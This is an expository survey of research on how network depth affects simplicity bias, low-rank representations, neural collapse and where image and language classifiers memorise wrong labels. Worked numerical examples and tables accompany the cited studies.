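A network biased towards simple functions can still learn complex ones, but its weights must be precise. When Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks to reproduce a photograph and then shuffled the weights within each layer, the function became simple again. The complexity depended on how the weights were arranged, as it does in the tent-map network. In networks with other types of unit, some of the complexity survived shuffling because it came from the size of the weights.

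The bias also does not always help. In another experiment, networks were given a list of whole numbers and trained to predict whether the remainder, after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4, fell in the lower part of its range. With smaller divisors, the answer alternates more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the version with 10, but with 7 and 4 they failed on new examples, even though they could fit the training data perfectly. Some networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units generalised on all three after the researchers adjusted the scale of the units' inputs. Generalisation therefore depends on whether the functions a network is biased towards resemble the one it has to learn, and a deeper or simpler network does not always generalise better.

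With 64 grid points in each direction, these measures can't detect more than 32 waves across the image, too few to resolve the 512 teeth of a ten-fold sawtooth. They also cover only two inputs, because a grid with the same spacing in thousands of dimensions would be impossibly large. Random weights also don't reflect the biases that training adds, such as a bias towards low-rank representations in deep networks.

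### Why can depth still raise conceptual capacity?

Szymanski and colleagues found that deeper random ReLU networks had higher conceptual capacity on average. This need not contradict the finding that random ReLU networks stay simple as they get deeper, because the same function can be complex by one measure and simple by the other.

The function f(x, y) = x² + y² − ½ is a smooth bowl that a ReLU network can approximate closely. Teney and colleagues' measures would rate it as simple, because it is a polynomial of order two and varies slowly. It is positive at the four inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which lie on a circle around the centre. But the linear approximation at each of these inputs slopes in a different direction, and is positive at that input and negative at the other three.

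Any two of the four linear classifiers therefore agree on half of the inputs. The similarity matrix has eigenvalues 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a conceptual capacity of 1.55 bits, out of a maximum of two. This measure extends each local approximation to distant inputs, where a modest change in slope can reverse the label, so it can be high even for a function with no rapid oscillations.

The fixed parameter budget may also contribute. Under this budget, Szymanski and colleagues' network with ten hidden layers has about 4,270 units, compared with 664 in the network with one. Hanin and Rolnick's result implies that the ten-layer network should start with roughly six times as many linear regions along a line, even if depth itself has no effect. The extra regions would barely affect Teney and colleagues' measures if the bends between them were small, since many small bends can add up to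 a smooth curve.

The inputs also differ, because Szymanski and colleagues measured capacity on photographs, where the slope can change in thousands more directions than it can for a function of two inputs. To find out how much of the increase comes from depth, one could use the same photographs to measure conceptual capacity in random networks with the same number of units but different numbers of layers.

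## How complex are deep networks after training?

After training, a deeper network can be simpler than a shallower one by one measure and more complex by another. In plain stacks of layers, gradient descent tends to give deeper networks lower-rank representations, which vary in fewer directions. But extra layers can make a classifier rely more on features that take more layers to compute. Neither change guarantees better predictions on new inputs.

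### Why depth lowers rank

The low-rank bias is easiest to see in a linear problem. Suppose we know some of the numbers in a 100 by 100 table and want to predict the others. Many tables agree with the known numbers, so a perfect fit does not determine the missing ones. If the true table has low rank, meaning that its rows are all combinations of a few patterns, a method that prefers low-rank tables should predict the missing numbers well.

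In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) predicted the missing numbers in a table by writing it as a product of N matrices, which is a linear network with N layers of weights. They trained the matrices by gradient descent to match the known numbers. Every matrix was 100 by 100, so adding more did not change which tables the network could represent. When the true table had rank 5 or 10 and few numbers were known, products of three or four matrices predicted the missing numbers much better than products of two. When more numbers were known, all three depths did well.

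Depth matters here because it changes how fast each pattern grows during training. The strength of a pattern is a singular value σ of the table. If the matrices start out small and balanced, and the learning rate is very low, then

dσ/dt = N × σ^(2 − 2/N) × g

where g is how strongly the loss would fall if the pattern grew. Take two patterns with the same g and strengths of 0.1 and 0.01.

| Matrices (N) | Exponent of σ | Growth rate of the stronger pattern relative to the weaker |
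|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 22 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 32 |

With two matrices, a pattern ten times as strong as another grows ten times as fast, so both grow by the same percentage. With three or more, the stronger pattern also grows by a higher percentage. Weak patterns grow so slowly that training may fit the known numbers before these patterns have grown much. The resulting table has a few strong patterns and many negligible ones.

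Most of the benefit came from adding the third matrix, and in a closer comparison the results with four matrices were indistinguishable from those with three. With two matrices, starting from smaller weights also lowered the rank, so a smaller initial scale can partly substitute for depth. The bias toward low rank improved predictions because the true tables had low rank.

*The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) extended the hypothesis to nonlinear networks, proposing that deeper ones tend to find representations of lower effective rank. The 2023 journal version reports that the bias is present before and after training. Huh and colleagues also replaced single linear layers in nonlinear networks with several consecutive linear layers. This lowered the rank and improved generalisation on CIFAR and ImageNet, although the extra layers add no expressivity.

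### When low rank separates the classes worse

Low rank can also be harmful. Classifiers trained well past zero training error often reach neural collapse, in which all training images of a class have nearly the same representation in the last hidden layer and the classes are as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the class averages, measured from their common centre, are about 96 degrees apart and span nine dimensions.

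In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied how depth affects this arrangement, using a simplified model that treats the representations as free parameters, as if the earlier layers could produce any representation. A series of L weight matrices, with no ReLUs between them, turns the representations into class scores. Training does not penalise large weights, so any preference for low rank must come from depth and gradient descent.

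The preference arises because low-rank matrices lose less of their size when multiplied together. A matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. If a layer has norm 1 and r equal singular values, each of them is 1/√r. When L such layers are aligned, so that the output directions of one are the input directions of the next, their singular values multiply. The product has r singular values of r^(−L/2), and its norm is

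√r × r^(−L/2) = r^((1−L)/2)

For four layers, the norm is 0.35 at rank 2 and 0.03 at rank 10. For ten layers, it is 0.04 and 0.00003.

A larger norm helps only if the classes are still far enough apart. The table compares three ways to arrange ten classes by the smallest gap between the right class's score and any other class's score. Every matrix has norm 1, and the count of matrices includes the matrix of representations.

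| Arrangement | Rank | Smallest angle between classes | Gap with 2 matrices | Gap with 4 | Gap with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | 9 | 96° | 0.111 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| Five pairs of opposites | 5 | 90° | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.00016 |
| Evenly spaced on a circle | 2 | 36° | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.00119 |

Neural collapse gives the largest gap with two matrices, the pairs give the largest with four, and the circle gives the largest with ten. This agrees with Garrod and colleagues' theorems. With six or more classes, neural collapse stops being the best solution once two weight matrices follow the representations. As the number of matrices goes to infinity, the circle becomes the best solution among those that meet certain symmetry conditions.

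A solution with a larger gap between the right class's score and the others, for the same size of weights, can have a lower training loss even if it separates the classes worse. For example, if the right class leads by 1 in a two-class problem, the loss is 0.31. Multiplying all the scores by five reduces the loss to 0.007 without changing any prediction. Low-rank solutions gain confidence in this way while their classes move closer together, so Garrod and colleagues suggest that they may overfit more. Training error, unlike training loss, does not depend on confidence, so it would not reveal the difference.

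Effective rank is calculated from the singular values of the score matrix, in the same way that conceptual capacity gives an effective number of concepts. With 16 classes and initial weights chosen to make the training equations tractable, effective rank fell from 15 at L = 1 to about 4 in very deep models, the lowest value possible in that setting. It also fell with depth when the initial weights were random, but other factors affected it too. In two examples with ten classes and L = 3, it ended at 8.9 and 4.3.

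Greater width weakens the bias toward low rank. The growth law in this model has the same exponent as in matrix factorisation, so strong patterns outgrow weak ones only if their strengths differ at the start. In very wide networks with random weights, all the patterns needed for neural collapse start growing at nearly the same rate. Garrod and colleagues think this helps to explain why neural collapse is so common in practice. If the same holds in ordinary networks, adding layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed should lower the rank both by increasing depth and by making the layers narrower.

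To test the theory on images, they attached between one and eight fully connected layers to a ResNet-20 and trained the whole network on MNIST or CIFAR-10 for thousands of passes. Effective rank fell as they added layers, more strongly on MNIST. Across 45 MNIST networks, those with lower rank generally did worse on new images. But the networks also differed in the number and width of their added layers, and either could affect generalisation in other ways, so the correlation does not show that low rank caused the worse results.

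These results may be compatible with the improvements that Huh and colleagues report. In a layer with 512 units, reducing the rank of the representation from 512 to nine could remove differences between images of the same class. Reducing it from nine to two forces ten classes into a plane. Both changes lower the rank, but the first should help a classifier and the second should hurt it.

### Residual connections can reverse the effect

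In networks with residual connections, depth can favour neural collapse instead. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best possible weights for such networks come closer to producing neural collapse as the number of blocks grows. The proof is for networks with layer normalisation and a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

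A rough calculation shows why. Suppose L blocks together have to change a representation by a fixed amount. Each block has to contribute only about 1/L of the change, so it needs weights of about that size. The squared weights add up to about L × 1/L² = 1/L, so the penalty on the blocks shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper. Layer normalisation fixes the length of the final representation, which removes the advantage that low-rank solutions had in the plain model. Only the penalty on the output layer remains, and neural collapse minimises the loss and this penalty together.

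This calculation assumes one linear layer per block. With two, as in standard transformers, each layer needs weights of about 1/√L, so the sum of their squares does not shrink as depth increases. The proof for these networks requires a weaker penalty as they get deeper. The theorem also concerns the best weights, which training may not find. However, in experiments with ResNets and vision transformers (which process images), Súkeník and colleagues found more collapse in deeper networks.

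Garrod and colleagues' ResNet-20 also had residual connections, but the layers they added to it did not. Szymanski and colleagues' depth experiment used plain networks, which could have had a low-rank bias. That bias would not necessarily have affected conceptual capacity, which stayed steady as depth increased in the trained networks.

The effect of depth can also depend on the training algorithm. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes each gradient at slightly shifted weights, where the loss is higher. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) compared SAM with gradient descent on a single example with two features, one twice as large as the other. In a one-layer linear network, both methods converged to the same rule. In a two-layer network where each feature had its own weights, gradient descent came to rely on the larger feature. One version of SAM relied on the smaller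 feature first and then shifted to the larger one. Another could end up relying on the smaller feature alone, depending on the starting weights. Huh and colleagues found the low-rank bias robust to the choice of learning method, but in this example the effect of adding a layer differed between methods.

### How many layers does a feature need?

Ren and colleagues measure the computation a representation requires by the smallest number of nonlinear layers that can compute each part of it, which they call the part's complexity order. Rank does not measure this, because nine directions might all be simple weighted sums of the pixels, while a single direction might take 20 layers to compute.

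To find these parts, they trained six new networks, with 4, 7, 13, 25, 49 and 97 ReLU layers, to imitate the output of a trained classifier's last convolutional layer. Suppose one number in the classifier's representation of an image is 5.0, and the three shallowest imitators output 3.8, 4.5 and 4.9. Then the part with order up to 4 is 3.8, the part with order 5 to 7 is 0.7, the part with order 8 to 13 is 0.4, and 0.1 remains for higher orders.

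In principle, the order depends on the imitators' width, because one sufficiently wide hidden layer can reproduce any values on a finite set of images. In one test, however, changing the number of channels in the imitators had little effect on the distribution of orders. An imitator may also fail because of its training. Even a network as deep as the original could not fully reproduce the original's representation, so Ren and colleagues use the results only to compare networks.

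One experiment varied task difficulty by training networks with 19 ReLU layers to reproduce the outputs of random networks with 0, 2, 8, 26 or 80 ReLU layers. The trained network contained more high-order components when the random network was deeper. Random ReLU networks are simple by other measures at any depth, but even a slowly varying function may take many layers to reproduce closely.

A component is reliable if other networks trained on the same task also learn it, up to a linear transformation. In ResNets with 8 to 44 layers, training on more CIFAR-10 images made the components more reliable but hardly changed their complexity.

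**Overfitting.** Ren and colleagues compared how much each component added to the gap between test and training loss with how much it reduced the training loss. Simple components usually overfitted more when the network had learned them from fewer images. Complex components showed no clear pattern, possibly because they had little effect on the classifier's outputs. Simple features can therefore overfit too, and a high order is not in itself a sign of memorisation.

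Depth affected which components reduced the training loss most relative to their size. In ResNets with 8 and 14 layers, simple components reduced it much more than complex ones. In deeper ResNets, components of medium order tended to reduce it most. This is some evidence that deeper networks rely on different features, which must be true for Szymanski and colleagues' claim to hold. But the comparison uses training loss, so it does not show that those features are better for new images.

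Ren and colleagues also predicted the accuracy of ResNets from eight numbers describing their reliable and unreliable components. On CIFAR-10, the predictions were off by 2.7 percentage points on average, while the actual accuracies ranged from 29% to 73%. However, the training sets ranged from 200 to 5,000 images. More images improve both reliability and accuracy, so the predictions may depend mainly on the size of the training set.

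### What simple and complex features do

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), Fel, Béthune and colleagues followed individual features through the training of a ResNet50 on ImageNet. They extracted 10,000 features, each a direction in the activations of the network's last hidden layer. That is about five times the number of units in the layer, which is possible because the directions can overlap.

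Their complexity score depends on how early in the network a linear function can read off the feature:

complexity = 1 − (average readability over the layers)

If a feature has readability 0.9 at every layer, its complexity is 0.1. If its readability is zero in the first nine of ten layers and 0.9 in the last, its complexity is 0.91. The simplest features responded to things like grass, sky, lines and watermarks. Features related to people had medium complexity, and the most complex included features for whiskers and insect legs.

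More complex features generally became readable in the last hidden layer later in training, but there were many exceptions. The correlation between a feature's complexity and how late it became readable was nearly 0.5.

For the 100 simplest features, the residual connections carried nearly all the information from the third block onwards, and later layers changed it little. The 100 most complex features formed gradually, through both the residual connections and the layers they bypass. A deep residual network can therefore use simple features without recomputing them at every layer.

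Fel and colleagues then measured how much each feature contributed to the class scores. After the first pass through the data, important features were no simpler than others. By the end of training, after 90 passes, simple features mattered most. The average complexity of all features rose quickly and then levelled off, but the most important 1% became simpler, meaning they became readable in earlier layers.

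This suggests that training moves important computations towards the input. Part of the trend may come from the complexity score, though, because the score relies on the assumption that each layer makes features as easy to read linearly as it can. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails early in training, when the score may overstate complexity. They also studied only one network, so their results do not show whether a deeper one would use more complex features.

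Simple features can matter most in Fel and colleagues' analysis even if medium-order components are important in Ren and colleagues' deeper networks, because the two studies measured different things. Fel and colleagues measured a feature's total contribution to the class scores, while Ren and colleagues measured a component's contribution to reducing the loss, divided by the component's size. A small component can therefore score high on the second measure but contribute little overall.

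### Does simpler mean better on new data?

One of Ren and colleagues' experiments suggests that discarding complexity can improve accuracy. When they replaced the last convolutional output of trained ResNets with the seven-layer imitator's version, accuracy on CIFAR-10 increased. The discarded part was probably partly noise. But the imitator was newly trained, and it may have smoothed out errors in ways unrelated to the number of layers.

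Simplicity is harmful when the simplest rule that fits is a shortcut. For example, a network that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds can do well by checking for water in the background, but this fails for a duck on grass. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that which rule a network learns depends on how much data it has. They model training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. For N examples, the cost in bits is

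total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

where the extra bits reflect how far the rule's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose there are three rules with the following costs.

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per image | Total for 500 images | Total for 10,000 | Total for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.5 | 350 | 5,100 | 50,100 |
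| Shape of the bird | 600 | 0.1 | 650 | 1,600 | 10,600 |
| Shape and exact location | 5,600 | 0 | 5,600 | 5,600 | 5,600 |

Below 1,250 images, the background rule best balances simplicity and accuracy. Between 1,250 and 50,000, the shape rule does, and this rule should also work in new places. Above 50,000, the best balance comes from recognising each location and learning which birds are common there. That rule is the most accurate on photographs from the same places but may fail elsewhere. A preference for simplicity is therefore harmful with little data, because it favours the background rule. With more data, it can protect the network from learning a complicated rule that doesn't transfer.

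Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. The network had to judge whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and could use its shape, a colour correlated with the answer, or watermarks that revealed which of several sources the image came from. To use the watermarks, it had to memorise many arbitrary patterns. As the training set grew, networks switched between types of feature in the way the theory predicts.

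In this example, a network can have low test error without having learned the better concept. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so the background rule and the location rule can both do well on them. Only images from new places would show that the shape rule is better.

Even for a single network, the best degree of simplicity depends on the kind of new data. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the simplicity bias of CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. They smoothed the ReLU units in ResNets and rescaled layer normalisation in vision transformers.

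Chang and colleagues first had to replace an existing measure of complexity, which tracks how much a model's output changes as one image blends into another. That measure can confuse complex functions with simple ones that have large outputs. For instance, 10x is a straight line, yet it changes faster than 0.1 sin(50x), whose slope never exceeds 5. Their replacement divides the model's sensitivity to coarse image patterns by its sensitivity to fine ones. In a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, smoothing the units raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, while the older measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32.

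After fine-tuning, models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images from new sources and on images altered to fool a different model. More complex models did better on images altered to fool the model being tested. Vision transformers started with a stronger simplicity bias than ResNets and generally needed less strengthening of that bias. On some tasks, Chang and colleagues got the best results by making the transformers more complex.

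## In which layers does memorisation happen?

When image classifiers memorise wrong labels, the representations in the last few layers usually change most. But the memorised answers often depend on units throughout the network, so it may be impossible to assign them to particular layers.

Where a network memorises is a separate question from how much it memorises. If a network with five hidden layers and another with ten both fit the same 5,000 wrong labels, they have memorised equally many labels, whether the relevant weights are in the last layer or spread across all layers. Finding memorisation in later layers therefore does not imply that adding layers would increase it. Most research on location also examines networks of a single depth, or compares architectures that differ in much more than depth.

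### Separating the classes layer by layer

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) studied networks that had memorised random labels. In their main experiment, they randomised half of the labels in CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and trained VGG16 until it fitted nearly all of them. They then grouped the randomly labelled images by the label used in training and, separately, by true class. A layer that has memorised the labels should separate the images well by training label, while a layer that has learned only general features should separate them by true class.

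They measured separability with a quantity called manifold capacity. Each group as a whole receives a random yes-or-no label, and a linear classifier has to reproduce these labels from the layer's representation. The capacity is

capacity = P / N

where P is the number of groups and N is the number of features at which about half of the random labellings become possible.

There were 100 groups of 50 images. If the images in a group had nothing in common, the classifier would have to fit 5,000 unrelated points. A linear classifier can typically fit random labels on about twice as many points as it has features, so it would need about 2,500 features, giving a capacity of 0.04 (100/2,500). If the groups were compact enough that 1,000 features were enough, the capacity would be 0.1 (100/1,000). Capacity rises when the groups are less spread out (a smaller radius) or spread in fewer directions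 (a lower dimension).

When test accuracy peaked, the groups based on random labels had a capacity close to 0.04 in every layer. The same images grouped by true class became easier to separate with each layer, much as new images did, although the network had never received their true labels. By the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed. But from the 12th of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers onwards, the random-label groups abruptly became easier to separate, as their radius and dimension fell. The true-class groups became harder to separate than they had been at peak test accuracy.

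If changes in the late layers cause the loss of test accuracy, restoring their earlier weights should undo it. Stephenson and colleagues tested this by rewinding, which means resetting one layer to its weights from earlier in training and leaving the other layers unchanged. Rewinding VGG16's last convolutional layer brought test accuracy back to more than 90% of its peak. Rewinding the last two layers of ResNet-18 had a similar effect. In AlexNet, an older and shallower convolutional network, rewinding the last layer recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy.

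Stephenson and colleagues also explained why networks fit correct labels first. A label's effect on an output weight depends on how far the average activation of the images with that label is from the average over all images. In their experiment, each label had about 250 randomly labelled images. If those images' activations vary by about 1 around the overall average, the differences mostly cancel and leave about 1/√250 = 0.06. Correctly labelled images share features, so their differences add up. If their activations are 0.5 above the overall average, their influence is about eight times as large. This does not explain where memorisation happens. The researchers left open why the early layers, where gradients had not vanished, behave so differently from the late ones.

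In a small network with five hidden layers, trained on artificial data, the random-label groups became easier to separate after the second hidden layer, so memorisation affected a larger share of the layers than in VGG16. Perhaps memorisation needs only a few layers at the end, which would leave a deeper network with more layers of general features. That would fit the claim that deeper networks memorise better concepts, but these two networks differ in design and data as well as depth.

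### When does a prediction settle?

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, reached a similar conclusion by following individual images through the network. For each image, they found the 30 training images with the representations most similar to its own at each layer, and took their most common label. An image's prediction depth is the first layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer. For example, if the labels at successive layers are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog and the network answers "dog", the prediction depth is the fourth layer.

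Predictions for typical images settled in early layers, while those for mislabelled or confusing images settled in late layers. Images whose predictions settled in late layers also tended to be learned later in training. When Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, VGG16's early layers tended to place mislabelled images with their true class, and its later layers moved them to their assigned class.

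However, prediction depth depends on the training method as well as on the image, so a late prediction does not always indicate a difficult or memorised example. In another experiment, Baldock and colleagues used a very small learning rate and a loss that stops rewarding the network once the correct class has the highest score. The network then grouped even ordinary training images by class only in its last layers.

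Wang and Yang (2022), in *With Greater Distance Comes Worse Performance*, measured what each layer contributes by resetting it to its initial random weights. They trained five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the width and the share of random labels but not the depth. The deeper layers helped reduce training loss only when there was more noise to fit. Resetting them usually lowered the test loss, as one would expect if they mostly stored noise. How far the last layers' weights moved from their initial values also correlated with the gap between training and test loss.

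A lower test loss need not mean fewer mistakes, though. Suppose a network gives the right class a probability near 1 for 60% of images but only 0.001 for the other 40%. Its average loss is about 0.4 × 6.9 = 2.8. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a lower loss, 2.3, even though its predictions are no better than chance. Resetting a layer could therefore lower the loss just by making the network less confident.

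### Simple concepts in networks trained on noise

If the early layers learn general features even when the labels are random, simple visual properties should be readable from them. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, tested this with an Inception network trained on photographs of textures. They used probes, which are simple models that try to predict a property from a layer's representation. These probes used linear regression to predict measures of colour and texture.

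A network trained entirely on random labels encoded some of these measures in an early layer at least as well as one trained on true labels. For the share of cyan pixels, the mean squared error on held-out images was 0.032 with random labels and 0.070 with true labels. For orange, it was 0.29 with random labels and 0.21 with true labels. With an untrained network, the error for cyan was about 200,000. The regression must have failed in that case, because the share of cyan pixels lies between 0 and 1 and any constant guess in that range would have done far better. The comparison with the untrained network is therefore weak evidence of how much of this information came from training.

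Graziani and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST and probed the layers for each digit's area and other simple properties of its shape. Randomising more labels did not affect how well the first layer encoded these properties, but increasingly affected the deeper layers. This agrees with Stephenson and colleagues' results, but a first layer could preserve a digit's area without having learned anything about shape, because the area is close to the sum of the digit's pixel values.

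### A few units in many layers

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues disputed the view that memorisation happens in the last layers. They trained two ResNets and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), usually with 10% of the labels wrong.

Another study also rewound individual layers, as Stephenson and colleagues did, but measured whether the network still gave the wrong labels it had memorised. This tests memory more directly than accuracy on new images does. Rewinding the final layers had little effect, even when they were returned to a point in training when the network had fitted less than 20% of the wrong labels. The layers that mattered most for memorisation differed between architectures and datasets, and were often the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.

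They next reset one layer at a time to its initial weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the memorised wrong labels, although the layer's new weights were trained without those images. The other layers must have contained enough information to produce these labels. A failure to recover them is harder to interpret. While one layer was being retrained on MNIST, accuracy on the wrong labels reached over 70% but ended below 10%, so there were weights for that layer that preserved the memorised labels, but further training changed them.

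Maini and colleagues also looked for the individual units (usually whole channels of a convolutional layer) responsible for each prediction. In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, they switched off the most important units for an image, one at a time, until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 units for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. For both kinds of image, the units were spread across several layers in similar proportions.

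The number may be smaller because predictions for mislabelled images are easier to change, and not because the network stores wrong labels more compactly. Baldock and colleagues found that predictions that settle late also tend to have smaller margins, meaning that the leading class is less far ahead. Switching off the units for mislabelled images also did less damage to the network's other predictions, but that is expected when five units are removed instead of 16.

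Part of the paper's evidence is that the wrongly labelled 10% of images contributed about as much to the gradient as the other 90%, and pushed the weights in nearly the opposite direction in every layer. This may be weak evidence of where memorisation happens, because when the total gradient is close to zero, the two contributions must nearly cancel in every layer, wherever the network stores the labels.

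Training can also determine where memorisation happens. In a method that Maini and colleagues call example-tied dropout, some units are always active, while others are active only for particular training images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after they switched off the image-specific units.

| Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training images with correct labels | 99.9% | 90.8% |
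| Training images with wrong labels | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| Test images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

Of the images assumed to be correctly labelled, most of those the network then got wrong were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled in the original dataset.

### Why the methods disagree

In a simple example, a network has memorised the label "dog" for a photograph of a cat with a red collar. Its first layer learned to detect whiskers and collars from correctly labelled photographs. One of the many units in its second layer responds only to whiskers together with a red collar, and the output layer has a strong connection from that unit to "dog". Each method for locating memorisation would place this memory somewhere different.

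| Method | Result | Layers it would identify |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring separability | The photograph stays close to other cats until the output | Output |
| Switching off hidden units | Losing the collar unit or the combination unit changes the answer to "cat" | First and second |
| Rewinding to before the network memorised the label | The first layer already detected collars, but the other two had not yet formed their parts | Second and output |

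Retraining one layer on correct labels would probably give the same result as rewinding, because the first layer could relearn to detect collars from other photographs. None of the methods gives a wrong result for this network, because the memorised answer depends on a chain of steps, only some of which are specific to the photograph.

The example also helps explain how rewinding VGG16's last convolutional layer could restore test accuracy even though the three fully connected layers after it kept their final weights. Those layers may have stored part of the wrong answers but no longer received the signals that triggered them. The remaining disagreement with Maini and colleagues may come from differences in the experiments, since Stephenson and colleagues used five times the share of random labels, ten times as many classes and a different training schedule.

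Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested how reliable such methods are on four small language models, each with 12 transformer layers, using text classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. In a control experiment, they let only two chosen layers learn from a task with some wrong labels, so they knew where the memorisation was. Retraining layers, or swapping them with those of a model trained on correct labels, almost always identified one of the right layers. Gradients and probes did so only slightly more than 60% of the time. The control favours retraining and swapping, because these methods change whole layers and the control confines memorisation to whole layers.

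Dankers and Titov then trained all the layers on 12 tasks with 15% of the labels wrong. Changing a single layer usually removed less than 15% of the memorised labels. In the two cases they examined most closely, removing all the memorised labels required changing seven to ten layers. Early layers mattered more overall, the reverse of what Stephenson and colleagues found in image networks. The representations of mislabelled texts moved gradually from their true class towards the assigned one, beginning in the first layers, so changing an early layer could stop this shift before it had gone far.

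The location of memorisation also varied between tasks. Later layers were more involved on tasks where the model generalised better to new texts, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.75 across all models. Unlike most of the image networks, these models had been pretrained (on large amounts of text), which may also affect which layers need to change.

### Correct classes that remain readable

A network that gives wrong answers may still represent the information needed for the right ones. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for this latent generalisation in image networks trained on partly random labels. For each label, their probe finds the main directions in which a layer's representations of the training images vary. It then assigns a new image to the label whose directions best match the image's representation. Although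 the probe uses the same corrupted labels as the network, with one exception, every network had at least one layer where the probe's test accuracy was higher than the network's own. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy was more than double the network's in the best case.

This is possible because a group of images can have a recognisable common pattern even if most of their labels are wrong. Suppose there are ten classes of equal size and 80% of the images receive a random label, which may be the original one. Then 28% of the images labelled "cat" are cats, and each of the other classes makes up only 8%. A probe that detects the main pattern in the group can still find features of cats, but a network trained to zero error has to give the assigned label for every image.

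Some of this accuracy comes from the probe, not from anything the network has learned. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, applied the same probe to networks before training and got accuracy well above chance. With many random labels, probing the first layers of an untrained ResNet-18 gave higher accuracy than the trained network ever reached. In most of the other networks, probe accuracy rose early in training along with the network's own test accuracy, then fell less than test accuracy did as the network memorised the labels.

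The best results usually came from the layers with the most units, and a layer's position seemed to matter little. The choice of probe also mattered. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe trained to predict the given labels, often lost accuracy along with the network, perhaps because it was also fitting the wrong labels.

To test whether a network could use this information itself, Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced its output weights with one direction per class, calculated from the last hidden layer's representations. In most cases, test accuracy rose significantly without further training. In those networks, the last hidden layer still separated the true classes fairly well, and the output weights caused part of the loss in accuracy. The change did not help ResNet-18, and it lowered accuracy when fewer labels were random. No probe of that network's later layers had generalised better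 than the network itself.

### Telling individual images apart

Becker and colleagues instead measured how easily a simple classifier can tell individual training images apart. They trained a 12-block vision transformer on ImageNet with its ordinary labels. They also gave each image one of 100,000 random labels and trained an extra output layer, called a random-label prediction head, to predict it from the network's representation. The head's errors did not affect the rest of the network, so only the head was trained to predict the random labels.

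By the end of training, a head on the last block predicted about 70% of the labels correctly. Accuracy was nearly 0% for a head attached after the first block and generally higher for heads attached after later blocks. The head had about 77 million weights of its own, but it could not learn the labels when Becker and colleagues froze an untrained network and trained only the head. It therefore relied on something the network had learned.

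This shows that a linear layer can separate one image from another more easily at later blocks. Those blocks cannot add information about the image, because they can only work with what earlier ones pass on. Easier separation may help a network to memorise an exception, but it does not show that the network has memorised the image's ordinary label, so it does not establish that later layers memorise more.

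The pattern across layers also depended on how the network was trained. When Becker and colleagues penalised the network for making random labels predictable from its last block, the head on that block became much less accurate, but the heads on the second to sixth blocks became more accurate. Penalising all 12 blocks prevented this shift and lowered accuracy on the random labels at every depth, but it did not improve accuracy on new images, as penalising only the last block had done.

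## Do deeper image networks generalise better once they fit the data?

Deeper image networks do not reliably generalise better once they fit the data. In convolutional networks that fit their training images perfectly, adding layers has tended to improve predictions on new images up to some depth and then make them worse. Adding channels has more often continued to improve predictions.

### Why the training errors have to match

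As with language models, a deeper image classifier may do better on new inputs only because it has fitted its training data more closely. In a study by He and colleagues, a 34-layer residual network classified new ImageNet images more accurately than an 18-layer one, but it also had a considerably lower training error.

Suppose a shallow network misclassifies 10% of its training images and 28% of new images, while a deeper one misclassifies 5% and 25%. The deeper network has a lower test error but a larger gap between training and test error, 20 points instead of 18. If both networks had zero training error, the gap would equal the test error, and a closer fit to the training images couldn't explain a difference in test error. Szymanski and colleagues' depth experiment doesn't meet this condition, because training error fell slightly as depth increased.

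### ResNets with 10 to 100 layers

In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021) trained ResNets of 18 depths, from 10 to 100 layers including the output layer, on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used widths of 16, 32 and 64, where width is the number of channels in the first of the network's four stages. They trained each network for 500 passes on randomly cropped and flipped images, and averaged the results over three random starts. They report that all the networks reached nearly zero training loss.

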